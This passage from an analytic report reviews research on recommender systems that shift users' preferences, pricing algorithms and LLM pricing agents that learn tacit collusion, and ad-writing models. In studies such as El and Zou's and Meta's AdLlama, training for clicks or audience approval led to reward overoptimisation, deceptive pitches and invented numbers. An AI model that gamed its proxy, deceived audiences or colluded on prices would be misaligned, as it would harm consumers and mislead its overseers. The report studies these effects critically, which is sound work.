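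In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, simulated something closer to Russell's claim. Their simulated users choose less randomly when they hold certain preferences, which makes them easier to satisfy. Users also drift towards preferences that they expect the feed to serve well. A recommender that maximised long-run engagement scored 7.49, compared with 5.71 for one that considered only the next choice. But when the same recommendations were scored by users' initial preferences, the long-run recommender got −0.08 and the other got 1.99. The researchers acknowledge that they set up the simulation so that a long-run recommender would manipulate preferences, and that real settings may differ.

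The short-sighted recommender also changed users, though less. It had no incentive to do so, but people respond to what they see regardless.

Selecting the best-scoring programs can also restore the incentive that short-sighted training removes. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike demonstrated this with a simple game in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). At each step a program can invest, which loses it half a point now and gains it one point at the next step. A program rewarded only for the current step should never invest, and programs trained in the ordinary way almost never did. The researchers then trained many programs side by side, repeatedly replacing the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. A program that always invests gains a net half point per step, so it is more likely to be copied. In large groups, investing often spread even though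 each program's training still rewarded only the current step.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. They assumed that seeing an article makes users more interested in its topic, and that users return more often if they like the top article. Selecting among 20 recommenders by how well they predicted clicks produced accurate predictions sooner. This selection also changed users' interests faster and further, and narrowed the audience more quickly to a single type of user.

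An A/B test could have the same effect. Suppose a company tries two rankings for three months and keeps the one with more engagement. Each ranking serves the same people throughout, so if one changes their tastes early on, it gets the extra clicks later. The company could then select a ranking that changes its users, even though both rank posts by the next click. Moving programs between environments, so that one program's investment benefits another, largely solved the problem in Krueger and colleagues' simple game but did not work well in their news simulation.

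### What happened to real viewers

All these simulations assume that recommendations can change people substantially. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 8,883 people, using a website that looked like YouTube and showed real YouTube videos. In three of the four experiments, people first saw a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each of the next videos from four recommendations. Some people were shown three recommendations that took the same side as the video they had just watched, while others were shown an even split. People watched up to five videos, averaging 23 minutes in total, and gave their opinions roughly a week before watching and again straight afterwards.

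The slanted recommendations raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12. Someone choosing at random would have shifted by about 12 points just because different videos were on offer.

Opinions barely moved. Most effects were indistinguishable from zero, and the exceptions were two small conservative shifts in the third experiment, of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiments could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 to 0.04. The opening video, which the researchers assigned at random to moderates, had effects two or three times that large, so a single session was long enough to change some people's minds.

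In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed series of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The videos again had no substantial effect on their attitudes. YouTube's own recommendations did not become steadily more extreme in the researchers' data either, and extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones. But YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019, two years before the first experiment, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier versions may have radicalised people.

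Liu and colleagues point out that 23 minutes is long for this kind of research, since the median exposure in the comparable experiments they reviewed was 101 seconds. But 23 minutes is still very short compared with years of daily use. These experiments would not detect a shift of 0.005 per session. If a viewer had one session a week and each added a shift of that size, the total after a year would be 0.26, about a quarter of the scale. If each shift faded before the next session, the shifts would not accumulate. A single-session experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, and an average can conceal a few people who are easily influenced.

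Russell's argument also doesn't require people's opinions to change. A viewer who starts watching gun videos every evening becomes easier to recommend videos to, even if her view of gun control stays the same. And in these experiments the researchers decided how slanted the recommendations would be, so no software had the chance to learn that changing people improves its results.

The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues ran longer, for seven weeks. The ranked feed shifted some opinions but not which party people identified with. A summary by the University of St.Gallen suggests that such deeper loyalties may take much longer to shift. People kept following conservative activists, and those follows give a recommender new behaviour to learn from. But they don't show that X's software promoted the activists to make people more predictable, because a system that aimed only for the next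 click could have done the same.

Researchers have observed that a ranked feed can shift some political opinions, and that a brief change in what people see can affect their viewing for weeks. They have modelled, but not observed, the central part of Russell's claim, that software learns to steer people towards preferences that will lead to more clicks later. None of these field experiments compared a recommender trained on the next click with one trained on months of engagement. A platform could do this by randomly assigning users to one or the other, then showing both groups the same feed. If users of the second recommender had become easier to predict and had moved further from their original tastes than the others, that would be direct evidence for the claim.

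## How pricing algorithms came to hold prices high

Pricing software usually optimizes for profit, so its proxy is nearly the same as the seller's actual goal. The software can do what the seller hoped while competition weakens and buyers pay more. The harm is a supracompetitive price, one above the level that competition between the same sellers would produce.

Take two shops that sell rival computer games as downloads, so an extra copy costs them nothing. Each week a shop sells

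copies sold = 60 − 2 × own price + rival's price

Every dollar a shop adds to its price therefore loses it two customers, one of whom buys from the rival instead.

| Prices | Shop A's weekly profit | Shop B's weekly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $20 | $800 | $800 |
| Both charge $30 | $900 | $900 |
| A charges $22.50, B charges $30 | $1,012.50 | $675 |

At $20, neither shop can gain by changing its price alone, so this is the competitive price. A single owner of both shops would charge $30, the monopoly price. Both shops would earn more at $30, but each could then earn even more by undercutting the other, and this incentive normally brings prices down. Software can weaken the incentive by learning to retaliate, misjudging customers, or reacting so fast that undercutting gains little. People can also deliberately use software to keep prices high.

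### Learned retaliation

Suppose that whenever A undercuts B, both shops spend the next two weeks at $20 before returning to $30. A gains $112.50 in the first week and loses $100 in each of the next two, so undercutting doesn't pay. Cartels agree on such punishments. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) examines whether programs could arrive at them by trial and error, without being told to collude or being able to communicate.

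They used Q-learning, the method that Kasirzadeh and Evans used in their news simulation. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation (here, the prices both sellers charged last time) and a column for each price it could charge now. Each cell holds an estimate of the total future profit from charging that price in that situation. After each period, the program corrects the one cell it has just used:

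new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × highest Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the situation, a is the price charged, π is the resulting profit and s′ is the next situation. The last term uses the highest estimate among the prices a′ available in s′. The factor δ sets how much future profit counts, and α sets how much each experience changes the estimate.

With δ at 0.95, staying at $30 forever is worth $900 / 0.05 = $18,000 to a shop, while undercutting once and then enduring the two-week price war is worth $17,927. Suppose the program wrongly values undercutting at $18,200 but values the later situations correctly. With α at 0.15, one attempt lowers the estimate to about $18,159, and the estimate falls below $18,000 only after nine attempts. Calvano and colleagues' program chose among 15 prices and had 3,375 cells to fill in this way, so it learned slowly.

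The researchers measured the result with an index:

profit gain = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit-gain index is 0% at the competitive price and 100% at the monopoly price. Two sellers reached average gains of 70% to 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of experimentation. The index can overstate the effect on buyers, because profit changes little near the monopoly price. The two game shops would score 80% by charging about $25.50, only a little over halfway from the competitive price of $20 to the monopoly price of $30.

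A badly trained program might also charge too much by mistake, so high profits don't prove retaliation. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price too, and both then climbed back to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. The program that cut first ended up worse off in more than 95% of cases. The researchers also removed the conditions that retaliation depends on. Programs with no memory of past prices made only modest extra profits, and when δ fell to 0.35, so that future losses hardly mattered, the profit gain dropped from about 85% to 16%. Adding sellers made high prices harder to sustain but didn't prevent them, with a gain of 64% for three sellers and 56% for four.

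At a typical setting, the programs took 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years if prices change every hour. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, cut this to 50,000 periods, or nearly six years, by using a newer method called soft actor-critic. This method replaces the table with neural networks, so experience with one price also updates the estimates for similar prices. In 100 runs with two sellers, the programs first cut their prices and then raised them, ending with an average profit gain of about 30%.

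Frick then forced each seller in turn to undercut its rival for one period, and in 36% of these tests the cut brought no gain. That figure alone is weak evidence that the sellers had learned to retaliate against price cuts, because the share was already 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, and no cut is profitable at a fully competitive price anyway. Better evidence is that the rival in those 36% of tests cut its own price for one period and then gradually returned to the higher level. In the other tests undercutting was profitable, but the gain was typically only hundredths of a percent.

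### Demand models that leave out rivals

Many companies price with simpler software. It fits a line to the company's own past prices and sales, chooses the price that the line predicts will be most profitable, and refits the line as new sales come in. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) shows that such software can push prices up without any threats.

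Suppose both game shops begin by independently trying various prices around $10. Each shop's software correctly estimates that an extra dollar loses two sales, and raises the price to $17.50. It predicts 35 sales at that price, but the shop makes 42.5 on average because the other shop has also gone up to $17.50. The software has no data on the rival, so its new estimate understates how sensitive customers are to price, and it raises the price again. If the two prices always moved together, each shop would estimate that an extra dollar loses one sale instead of two. The best price on that estimate is $30, the monopoly price.

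Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Baek and colleagues proved that the two prices can start to move together, and keep doing so, even though the sellers experiment independently. This happens when all the sellers start at fairly similar prices on the same side of the competitive price. With two sellers, at least a quarter of all possible pairs of starting prices meet this condition. The researchers also worked out a limiting case in which both sellers start at the same average price, vary it very little and run the software indefinitely. Prices that start below the competitive price or above the monopoly price end at the monopoly price, while prices that start between the two stay where they began.

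In simulations of the Boston rental market based on estimates of real tenants' demand, rents also rose above the competitive level, quickly and from a broad range of starting points. But the simulations took actual rents as the competitive level and assumed that landlords use this pricing method, so they don't show that it has raised rents in Boston.

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, doubt that such prices would last. In their model, a seller that includes rivals' prices in its estimates earns more than one that ignores them, whatever the others do. Once every seller includes them, prices converge to the competitive level. Sellers that ignore their rivals also reach that level if they never stop experimenting, though the experiments cost them revenue. When experimentation faded over time, three runs with identical settings ended at different prices: one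 near the competitive price, one near the monopoly price and one in between.

This shows that sellers have a reason to switch to the better model, but a company has to discover that reason before acting on it. A manager who sees profits rising each month is unlikely to suspect that the demand estimate is wrong.

### Rules that react faster than rivals

Some pricing software follows a rule based on a competitor's price rather than learning. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, tracked allergy medicine prices at the five largest online retailers in the category. Two could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them early every Sunday morning. The fast retailers quickly followed the slow ones' price changes. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest, and the two weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

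Fast undercutting can raise everyone's prices, even though it looks like fierce competition. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* gives the example of a retailer whose software always charges $3 less than its rival. Suppose game shop B adopts this rule. Whenever A cuts its price by a dollar, B immediately does the same, so A gains one customer instead of two. A's most profitable price is now $28.50, which puts B at $25.50, and both are well above the competitive $20. A earns $812 a week and B earns $956. B's rule has made price cuts less effective, so A is right to expect less from them, whereas software that ignores its rival underestimates what a cut would win.

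B now earns more than the $900 it would get in a cartel that charged $30. In a later paper, *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay found that a single fast seller can raise prices substantially in this way even if its rival pursues only short-run profit and can't collude. The outcome can be worse for consumers than collusion. For the allergy medicines, they estimated that differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5%. That estimate comes from a model fitted to the market, because nobody has observed the same retailers without their software.

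Sellers on Amazon's marketplace can buy repricing tools that apply such rules. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff found that sellers who started using one cut their prices by 17% and that market prices fell by 10%. Buyers gained, but the companies that make the tools responded with "resetting" strategies. Suppose two sellers have undercut each other a cent at a time from $30 down to $15. Overnight, one seller's software raises its price back to $30, and the other's, set to stay a cent below, follows to $29.99. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, prices eventually rose by 11.4% after a seller adopted resetting. These cycles of undercutting and resetting were still rare, even among products where at least one seller used a repricing tool.

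Repricing rules can also go wrong in a way that profits nobody. In 2011, two Amazon sellers offered the same book about flies. As Brown and MacKay recount, one seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. One full round of updates therefore multiplied each price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684

If the more expensive copy had started at $100, its price would have reached $126.84 after one round, about $1,080 after ten, and more than $20 million after 52. The actual price reached nearly $24 million.

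Neither seller's pricing rule used sales or costs, so the price could keep rising even if nobody bought anything. When two sellers each set their price as a multiple of the other's, prices rise without limit if the product of the two multipliers is above 1, and fall towards zero if it is below 1. A maximum price in either seller's software would have stopped the rise.

### When people choose the result

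Software can also help people coordinate. RealPage, an American company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave the company confidential data on their rents and vacancies, which it used to recommend prices to each of them. Lawyers call this "hub-and-spoke" because competitors can coordinate through a central company without talking to each other.

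If the two game shops hired the same adviser, and it aimed to maximise their combined profit, it would tell both to charge $30. An adviser without that aim could still have a similar effect if it raised and lowered its clients' prices together. The resulting data would lead a shop to underestimate how many customers it would lose by raising its price alone.

Amazon's Project Nessie allegedly kept prices high without competitors sharing an adviser. According to a 2023 lawsuit by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, Nessie predicted which products other online shops would reprice to follow Amazon. The FTC alleges that Amazon raised those prices, kept them high once the others had followed, and earned more than $1 billion as a result. Amazon says the project was meant to stop its price matching from driving prices unsustainably low, and that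 it scrapped Nessie years ago.

The game shops show why such predictions are valuable. If A raises its price from $20 to $24 and B follows, A's profit goes up from $800 to $864. If B stays at $20, A's profit drops to $768. The rise is worth trying if the chance that B follows is more than one in three, or even lower if A can quickly reverse a failed rise.

If the allegations are right, people at Amazon and RealPage knew that Nessie and RealPage's software were meant to keep prices high. In contrast, nobody had designed the strategy that Calvano and colleagues' programs found for increasing profits.

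### German petrol stations

The strongest field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where automated pricing software became widely available in 2017. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change immediately to a public authority, which passes the prices on to apps for drivers. The rule was meant to increase competition, but the same data let software track every nearby rival's prices.

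No public record shows which stations adopted the software, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred it from the stations' behaviour. They measured how often each station changed its price per day, by how much, and how fast it responded to a rival, then found the week in which each measure changed most sharply. If at least two of these sharp changes came within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 30% of stations met this test, and most of the changes fell in mid-2017, when the software came onto the market.

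The final version of the study used four signs to judge whether a station had adopted the software: how many times a day it changed prices, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of its authors, list these signs in an article of the same name. By this test, about 20% of stations had adopted the software.

A well-run station might both buy the software and earn more for other reasons. To isolate the software's effect, the researchers used the share of each brand's other stations that had adopted it. They assumed that head offices helped their stations adopt the software, and a head office's decision shouldn't depend on conditions at one particular station. They estimated that adoption raised margins, the gap between the retail and wholesale price, by about 15%.

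Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that margins rose only at stations with local competitors. If the software had only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained as well. In local markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software. In the 2020 draft of the study, margins in two-station markets were 38% higher, or 3.2 cents a litre, where both stations had adopted it than where neither had, and did not change where only one had.

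The rise began about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which suggests that it learned to keep prices up. Stations in these pairs also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own price, as a station would to deter undercutting. They became no more likely to follow a price rise.

The evidence that software raised margins is therefore good, although who used it had to be inferred indirectly. It is less clear how the software raised them. Brown and MacKay point out that two sellers that change prices quickly and commit to pricing rules could produce the same pattern without learning to punish each other. The researchers also couldn't see whether neighbouring stations had bought the same product, so a shared vendor may have played a part. They say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software companies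 or petrol brands.

### Objections to the simulations

Sceptics say simulated collusion is too slow to matter, since no company would run a pricing program for decades while it learned. Calvano and colleagues reply that their programs started to raise prices long before they settled, and Frick's results reduce the time further. Even so, six years is much longer than the year or so it took for margins to rise at German petrol stations. If those stations' software learned to retaliate, it probably had some training beforehand. Clark and Ershov note that commercial programs train on historical data before they set live prices, which could account for much of the difference.

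A related objection is that the results are fragile. Baek and colleagues say that Q-learning programs collude only with carefully chosen settings, and Frick's newer programs often failed to learn effective threats. Calvano and colleagues found high profits across a wide range of learning settings, with unequal sellers and with fluctuating demand, but they tested only Q-learning programs. Companies may also choose not to use such programs if a rival can exploit the programs while they learn.

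High prices may also result from poor learning. Frick reports that another popular method, proximal policy optimisation, reached profit gains above 80% in about 5,000 periods, or seven months of hourly prices. Its programs charged high prices whatever their rivals did, so a competitor could have undercut them without punishment. Economists call this a mistake rather than collusion, though buyers would pay the high price until a competitor undercut it. Earlier work that Frick discusses used programs that, unlike Frick's, had enough economic theory to work out what every possible price would have earned, and their prices typically fell to the competitive level.

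Adding advertising to the simulations may also change the result. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman (2025) let sellers' programs choose both prices and advertising bids. The programs could then learn to bid less against each other, which lowers sellers' costs and can lower prices. The outcome depends on how much shoppers compare products, and prices rise above the competitive level when they compare a lot. Data from Amazon fit this prediction. Amazon shoppers typically look at just 15 products, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*, and Berman expects them to compare more for electronics than for toothpaste.

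Fisher (2025), in an article on the American Antitrust Institute's website, argues that any price cuts from pricing software are short-lived, partly because no pricing tool could make money if it lowered prices in all conditions. But a tool can pay for itself by winning customers from rivals, even if prices fall across the market as a result. Musolff found that Amazon sellers cut prices by 17% when they adopted repricing tools, and the later resetting strategies show how such cuts can be undone.

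These objections mostly concern programs that learn to retaliate. They don't apply to Brown and MacKay's fixed rules, which raise prices without learning, or to the evidence from petrol stations, which doesn't depend on simulation. Software has therefore probably raised some prices, but it remains unproven that independent programs commonly learn on their own to collude.

### Where the law stands

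Competition law mainly forbids agreements between competitors. Clark and Ershov explain that in most countries a company breaks no law by adopting pricing software on its own, even if its rivals do the same and prices rise. MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms*, argue that antitrust law therefore can't address price rises that happen without collusion. The same problem arises when language models set prices, and Fish and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, expect these models to be especially hard to regulate.

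One proposal is to regulate the pricing rules themselves. An authority can't inspect a human seller's intentions, but it can run a pricing program in a simulated market, force a rival to cut its price and observe the program's response. Such a test would catch the programs of Calvano and colleagues. It would miss software that ignores its rivals, because that software does not retaliate against price cuts. A rule that always undercuts by $3 might even look competitive.

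Antitrust law is easier to apply when competitors share a vendor. In November 2025, the Department of Justice announced a proposed settlement with RealPage. The company agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data when recommending a rent, and to train its models on confidential data only if it was at least 12 months old. It also agreed to change features that limited rent cuts and to accept a court-appointed monitor. It paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. Separately, RealPage's landlord customers had agreed to pay tenants more than $140 million to settle private lawsuits.

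A similar case against Las Vegas hotels failed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that the hotels had not restrained trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software. By then, the plaintiffs no longer claimed that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data. Some states have gone further than federal law. New York, for example, passed a law in 2025 against landlords setting rents with software that coordinates prices among them.

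On 28 October 2026, the FTC (2026) also opened an inquiry into personalised pricing, in which software charges different people different prices, and into personalised pay. Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart must provide information (James, 2026). Each has 45 days from receiving its order to describe the data, tools and procedures it uses, so the first answers are due in mid-December. The FTC is using a power to study markets and has not accused any of the companies of breaking the law.

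Personalised pricing sets each customer's price by what that customer would pay, and it doesn't depend on how rivals react. If a game shop's software could tell that one customer would pay $28 and another only $15, it could charge them those amounts. The first would pay more than the competitive price of $20, while the second would get a game they wouldn't have bought at $20. In one set of experiments that Assad and colleagues cite, personalised prices raised profits, but most customers benefited.

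FTC chair Andrew Ferguson is concerned that companies use people's browsing and other personal data to find the most a customer will pay and the least a worker will accept. Smalley (2026), in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*, reports that the FTC's orders also cover how ride-sharing and delivery companies set each worker's pay. A driver's offers may depend on how they use their phone or which earlier offers they accepted. A driver who takes a low fare on a slow night could then get lower offers, because the software has recorded that the driver will accept them.

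## Language models that write ads, set prices and run shops

The programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulations learned to keep prices high only through very long trial and error. A language model starts with knowledge of cartels, sales talk and refund policies, so it can suggest a price agreement in its first message to a competitor. It can also write new ads, while older software could only choose among ads people supplied. Most evidence on how such systems behave comes from simulations, but one large experiment ran in Meta's live ad-writing tool.

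### Training a writer on clicks

An advertiser who types an ad into Meta's Text Generation tool gets back several rewritten versions. The advertiser can edit them, ignore them, or run up to five versions at once, in which case Meta's delivery system favours the ones that do best. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained AdLlama, the language model behind a newer version of the tool, to write ads that attract clicks.

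The training data came from an older feature that lets advertisers test several texts of their own with the same picture and audience. Meta assembled about seven million pairs of ads that differed only in their text, and labelled the one with the higher click rate as the better of the two. It used these pairs to train a reward model, a program that gives any ad text a score r. Training fits the scores so that

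P(text 1 beats text 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Under the reward model, two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a one-point lead raises the chance to 73%. On pairs it had not seen, the model picked the winner 57% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. Part of the reason is that chance affects which text is labeled the winner. Meta used ads that were shown at least 2,000 times. If two texts have true click rates of 3.1% and 3.3% and users see each 2,000 times, the better one gets more clicks less than two-thirds of the time.

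AdLlama then wrote ads, the reward model scored them, and the training adjusted AdLlama to raise

score − β × (distance from the original model) − α × (length of the text)

The second term keeps the writing close to that of the model Meta started with, and the third counters a tendency to write too much. Even with both terms, the score kept rising after the text had started to become irrelevant or repetitive. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to overoptimisation, the failure that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes. They used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small set of human ratings to pick a version from before the decline. People could catch this exploit because the text was visibly bad, but a fluent ad that exaggerated what the product does might have passed the same check.

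For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta gave AdLlama to a randomly chosen half of 34,849 US advertisers and gave the rest a model trained only to imitate good ads. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. Given the standard error, the true increase could be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, which may account for part of the gain because the delivery system had more to choose from.

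The researchers call clicks a proxy for purchases, which were too rare to train on. They describe the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they report nothing about purchases, the accuracy of the ads or buyers' satisfaction. Clicks alone don't show that returns improved, and they predicted purchases poorly in the campaigns that Dalessandro and colleagues studied. All the researchers are current or former Meta employees.

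Meta trained AdLlama once on past results, and an advertiser had to select each text before it ran, so the system was not a closed loop. Selection gives someone who knows the product a chance to reject a false claim, as the reporter Jeff Horwitz did with his test ad. Jiang and colleagues propose feeding the results of AI-written ads back into training, so that the model could try new kinds of text and learn from the response.

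### Winning over a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked for the harm that Meta didn't measure. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, statements for election candidates and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

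The audience was another language model, GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two pitches for the same product, commented on them and chose which one to buy from. In one training method, the researchers kept the pitch that most characters preferred and trained the model that wrote the pitches to produce more like it. In the other, they also trained that model to predict the characters' comments.

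A third model, GPT-4o, judged texts about products and articles that the models that wrote them had not seen in training. It checked sales pitches for conduct that US consumer law would probably count as unfair or deceptive, and social media posts for numbers that were not in the article. El and Zou call such numbers disinformation.

| Task and writer | Training | Choices won against the untrained model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
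|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | Winning texts | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales, Llama | Winning texts and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | Winning texts | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Sales, Qwen | Winning texts and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Social media, Llama | Winning texts | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| Social media, Llama | Winning texts and comments | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
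| Social media, Qwen | Winning texts | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Social media, Qwen | Winning texts and comments | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

The paper's best-known result, that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, combines figures from two training methods. One method increased sales by 6.3% and deception by 5.7%, and the other increased sales by 5.9% and deception by 14.0%. The sales figures are margins above an even split of the choices, so they don't mean that a shop would sell that much more.

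The 14.0% increase is from about 23 flagged pitches to 27, out of 1,024. GPT-4o judged each set of pitches three times, and in two rounds it flagged 26 pitches both before and after training. Qwen's pitches were flagged more often after training but hardly sold any better, so deception doesn't seem to have won customers over.

The result for Qwen's social media posts is much firmer. Engagement rose by 7.5%, while the number of posts containing disinformation rose by 188.6%, from about 17 to 49, with nearly the same counts in all three rounds. Some of these errors are small, such as a post that said a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. Llama's posts, however, contained fewer invented numbers after training.

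El and Zou checked the judge by labelling 20 examples by hand for each kind of harm, half of them flagged and half not. The judge's labels mostly matched theirs, but such a small check can't rule out a false alarm rate of 1%. Among 1,024 pitches, that rate would produce about ten false alarms, which is more than the difference training made in any of the sales results.

The results also depended on the audience. Across all three tasks, the rate of flagged texts rose in 18 of 20 comparisons with the original characters, but in 13 of 20 when the researchers replaced them with profiles giving only age, sex, education, income, and urban or rural home. With these profiles, deceptive marketing and populist campaign language still increased, but invented numbers in campaign statements did not increase on average.

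Real people chose Llama's trained pitches over the untrained ones 56.2% of the time, almost the same rate as the simulated customers. This is good evidence that training made the pitches more persuasive. But both groups saw only the descriptions, so nobody could receive a watch case described as silicone and find that it was made of something else. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could penalise invented claims, which might reduce the problem.

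### Pricing without a training period

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested language models in the pricing game that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes their experiment in detail. Two copies of GPT-4 each set prices over 300 periods, with access to past prices, their own sales and profits, and their own notes. They could not message each other, and their instructions contained nothing about collusion. Prices still rose above the competitive level, and profits rose too.

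The wording of the instructions had a large effect on the prices the model set. Both versions told the model to explore different strategies and maximise long-run profit. The first added that it should not do anything to undermine profitability, while the second added that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices were much higher with the first version, sometimes above the monopoly price.

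The models' notes often mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether this affected prices, the researchers reset finished simulations to an earlier point, replaced the notes with text expressing fear of a price war, and ran them again. Prices were higher in the new runs. Each seller's price also tended to follow its rival's previous price, as it would if the sellers were punishing each other for undercutting.

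Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, object that this pattern doesn't prove punishment, because a seller that maximises only current profit will also lower its price somewhat when a rival does. To test for punishment directly, they copy the market, force one seller in the copy to lower its price for a single period, and compare the other seller's response in the two versions. If both sellers start at $1.81 and one is forced down to $1.63, a seller maximising current profit would cut its price by 5 to 8 cents, so only a larger cut counts as punishment.

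Only one of the nine pricing models they tested without further training, GPT-5.2, passed that threshold. It matched the cut in full, but prices reached a cartel-like level in only two of its eight sessions. Qwen3-8B charged more than the monopoly price but barely responded to its rival. When the researchers multiplied all the money amounts by ten, which should make no difference, its prices dropped to about the monopoly level. Its prices seem to have depended on the size of the numbers rather than on the market.

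Tran and Yu also trained a very small model with reinforcement learning. It learned to keep prices high against a rival that copied its last price, and to match price cuts against a rival that undercut it. When the researchers paired each version with a copy of itself, both kinds of pair could earn the same cartel profits, but only the second kind responded to a price cut, and only in four of nine training runs. A competition authority could not tell the two kinds apart from their prices and profits. The difference matters when the authority decides what to do next, because a new competitor could undercut the first kind without starting a price war.

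### When sellers use different models

Real competitors are likely to buy software from different companies. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets with four sellers, using the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek with reasoning off or minimal. Lee ran each market 20 times, for 200 periods each time. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The profit gain is Calvano and colleagues' index, which sets monopoly profit at 100%.

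| Sellers | Average price | Average profit gain | Runs with stable prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 of 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 of 20 |

The GPT sellers look competitive by profit alone, but they charged so much that some customers stopped buying. The rest paid more than a cartel would have charged.

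Much of the difference between models came from their opening prices. Every Gemini seller started at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, and both then lowered their prices for about 30 periods before they almost stopped changing them. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, however, prices stayed at 3.00, and the models described this in their notes as a stable cooperative arrangement, even though each seller was earning less than half its competitive profit. After period 30, Claude and Gemini sellers responded to a new undercut by lowering their own prices only about one time in five. High prices in these markets therefore lasted more because no seller tried a lower price than because sellers punished undercutting.

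Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. On average, mixed markets were about as collusive as uniform ones. The market with one seller of each kind had much lower profits than the average uniform market, but the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons Lee made.

In the mixed markets, Gemini kept prices up by holding the highest stable price, but the DeepSeek and Claude sellers earned more by charging a few cents less. A regulator that pursued the company whose software raised the price could therefore miss the companies that profited from it.

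### Warnings, penalties and new competitors

Wording can push prices up. Garra tested whether a sentence forbidding collusion, or either of two other remedies, would bring them down among pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers, with seven runs for each combination. The table shows how far prices were from the competitive level, with the monopoly price at 100%.

| Remedy | Instructions stressing profitability | Instructions mentioning undercutting |
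|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | −17% |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 24% | −4% |
| Penalty that grows with past overcharging | 8% | −9% |
| Third seller with random prices near the competitive level | −37% | −57% |

The penalty worked even though the models received no information about it except their lower profits. Adding a third seller had the largest effect, but a regulator can't easily do that in a real market, and prices that stay below the competitive level may drive sellers out.

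Other studies found different effects from warnings. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), an instruction to avoid collusion brought prices down almost to cost, below the competitive level. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Lee reports that outside enforcement reduced collusion but a ban in the instructions did not. The models in that study chose how much to sell, and the market set the price. The two studies used different models and markets, so their results may not conflict. Even where a warning works, a company has little reason to add an instruction that lowers its profits, and a regulator may be unable to check whether it did, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* acknowledges.

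### A simulated year in the vending business

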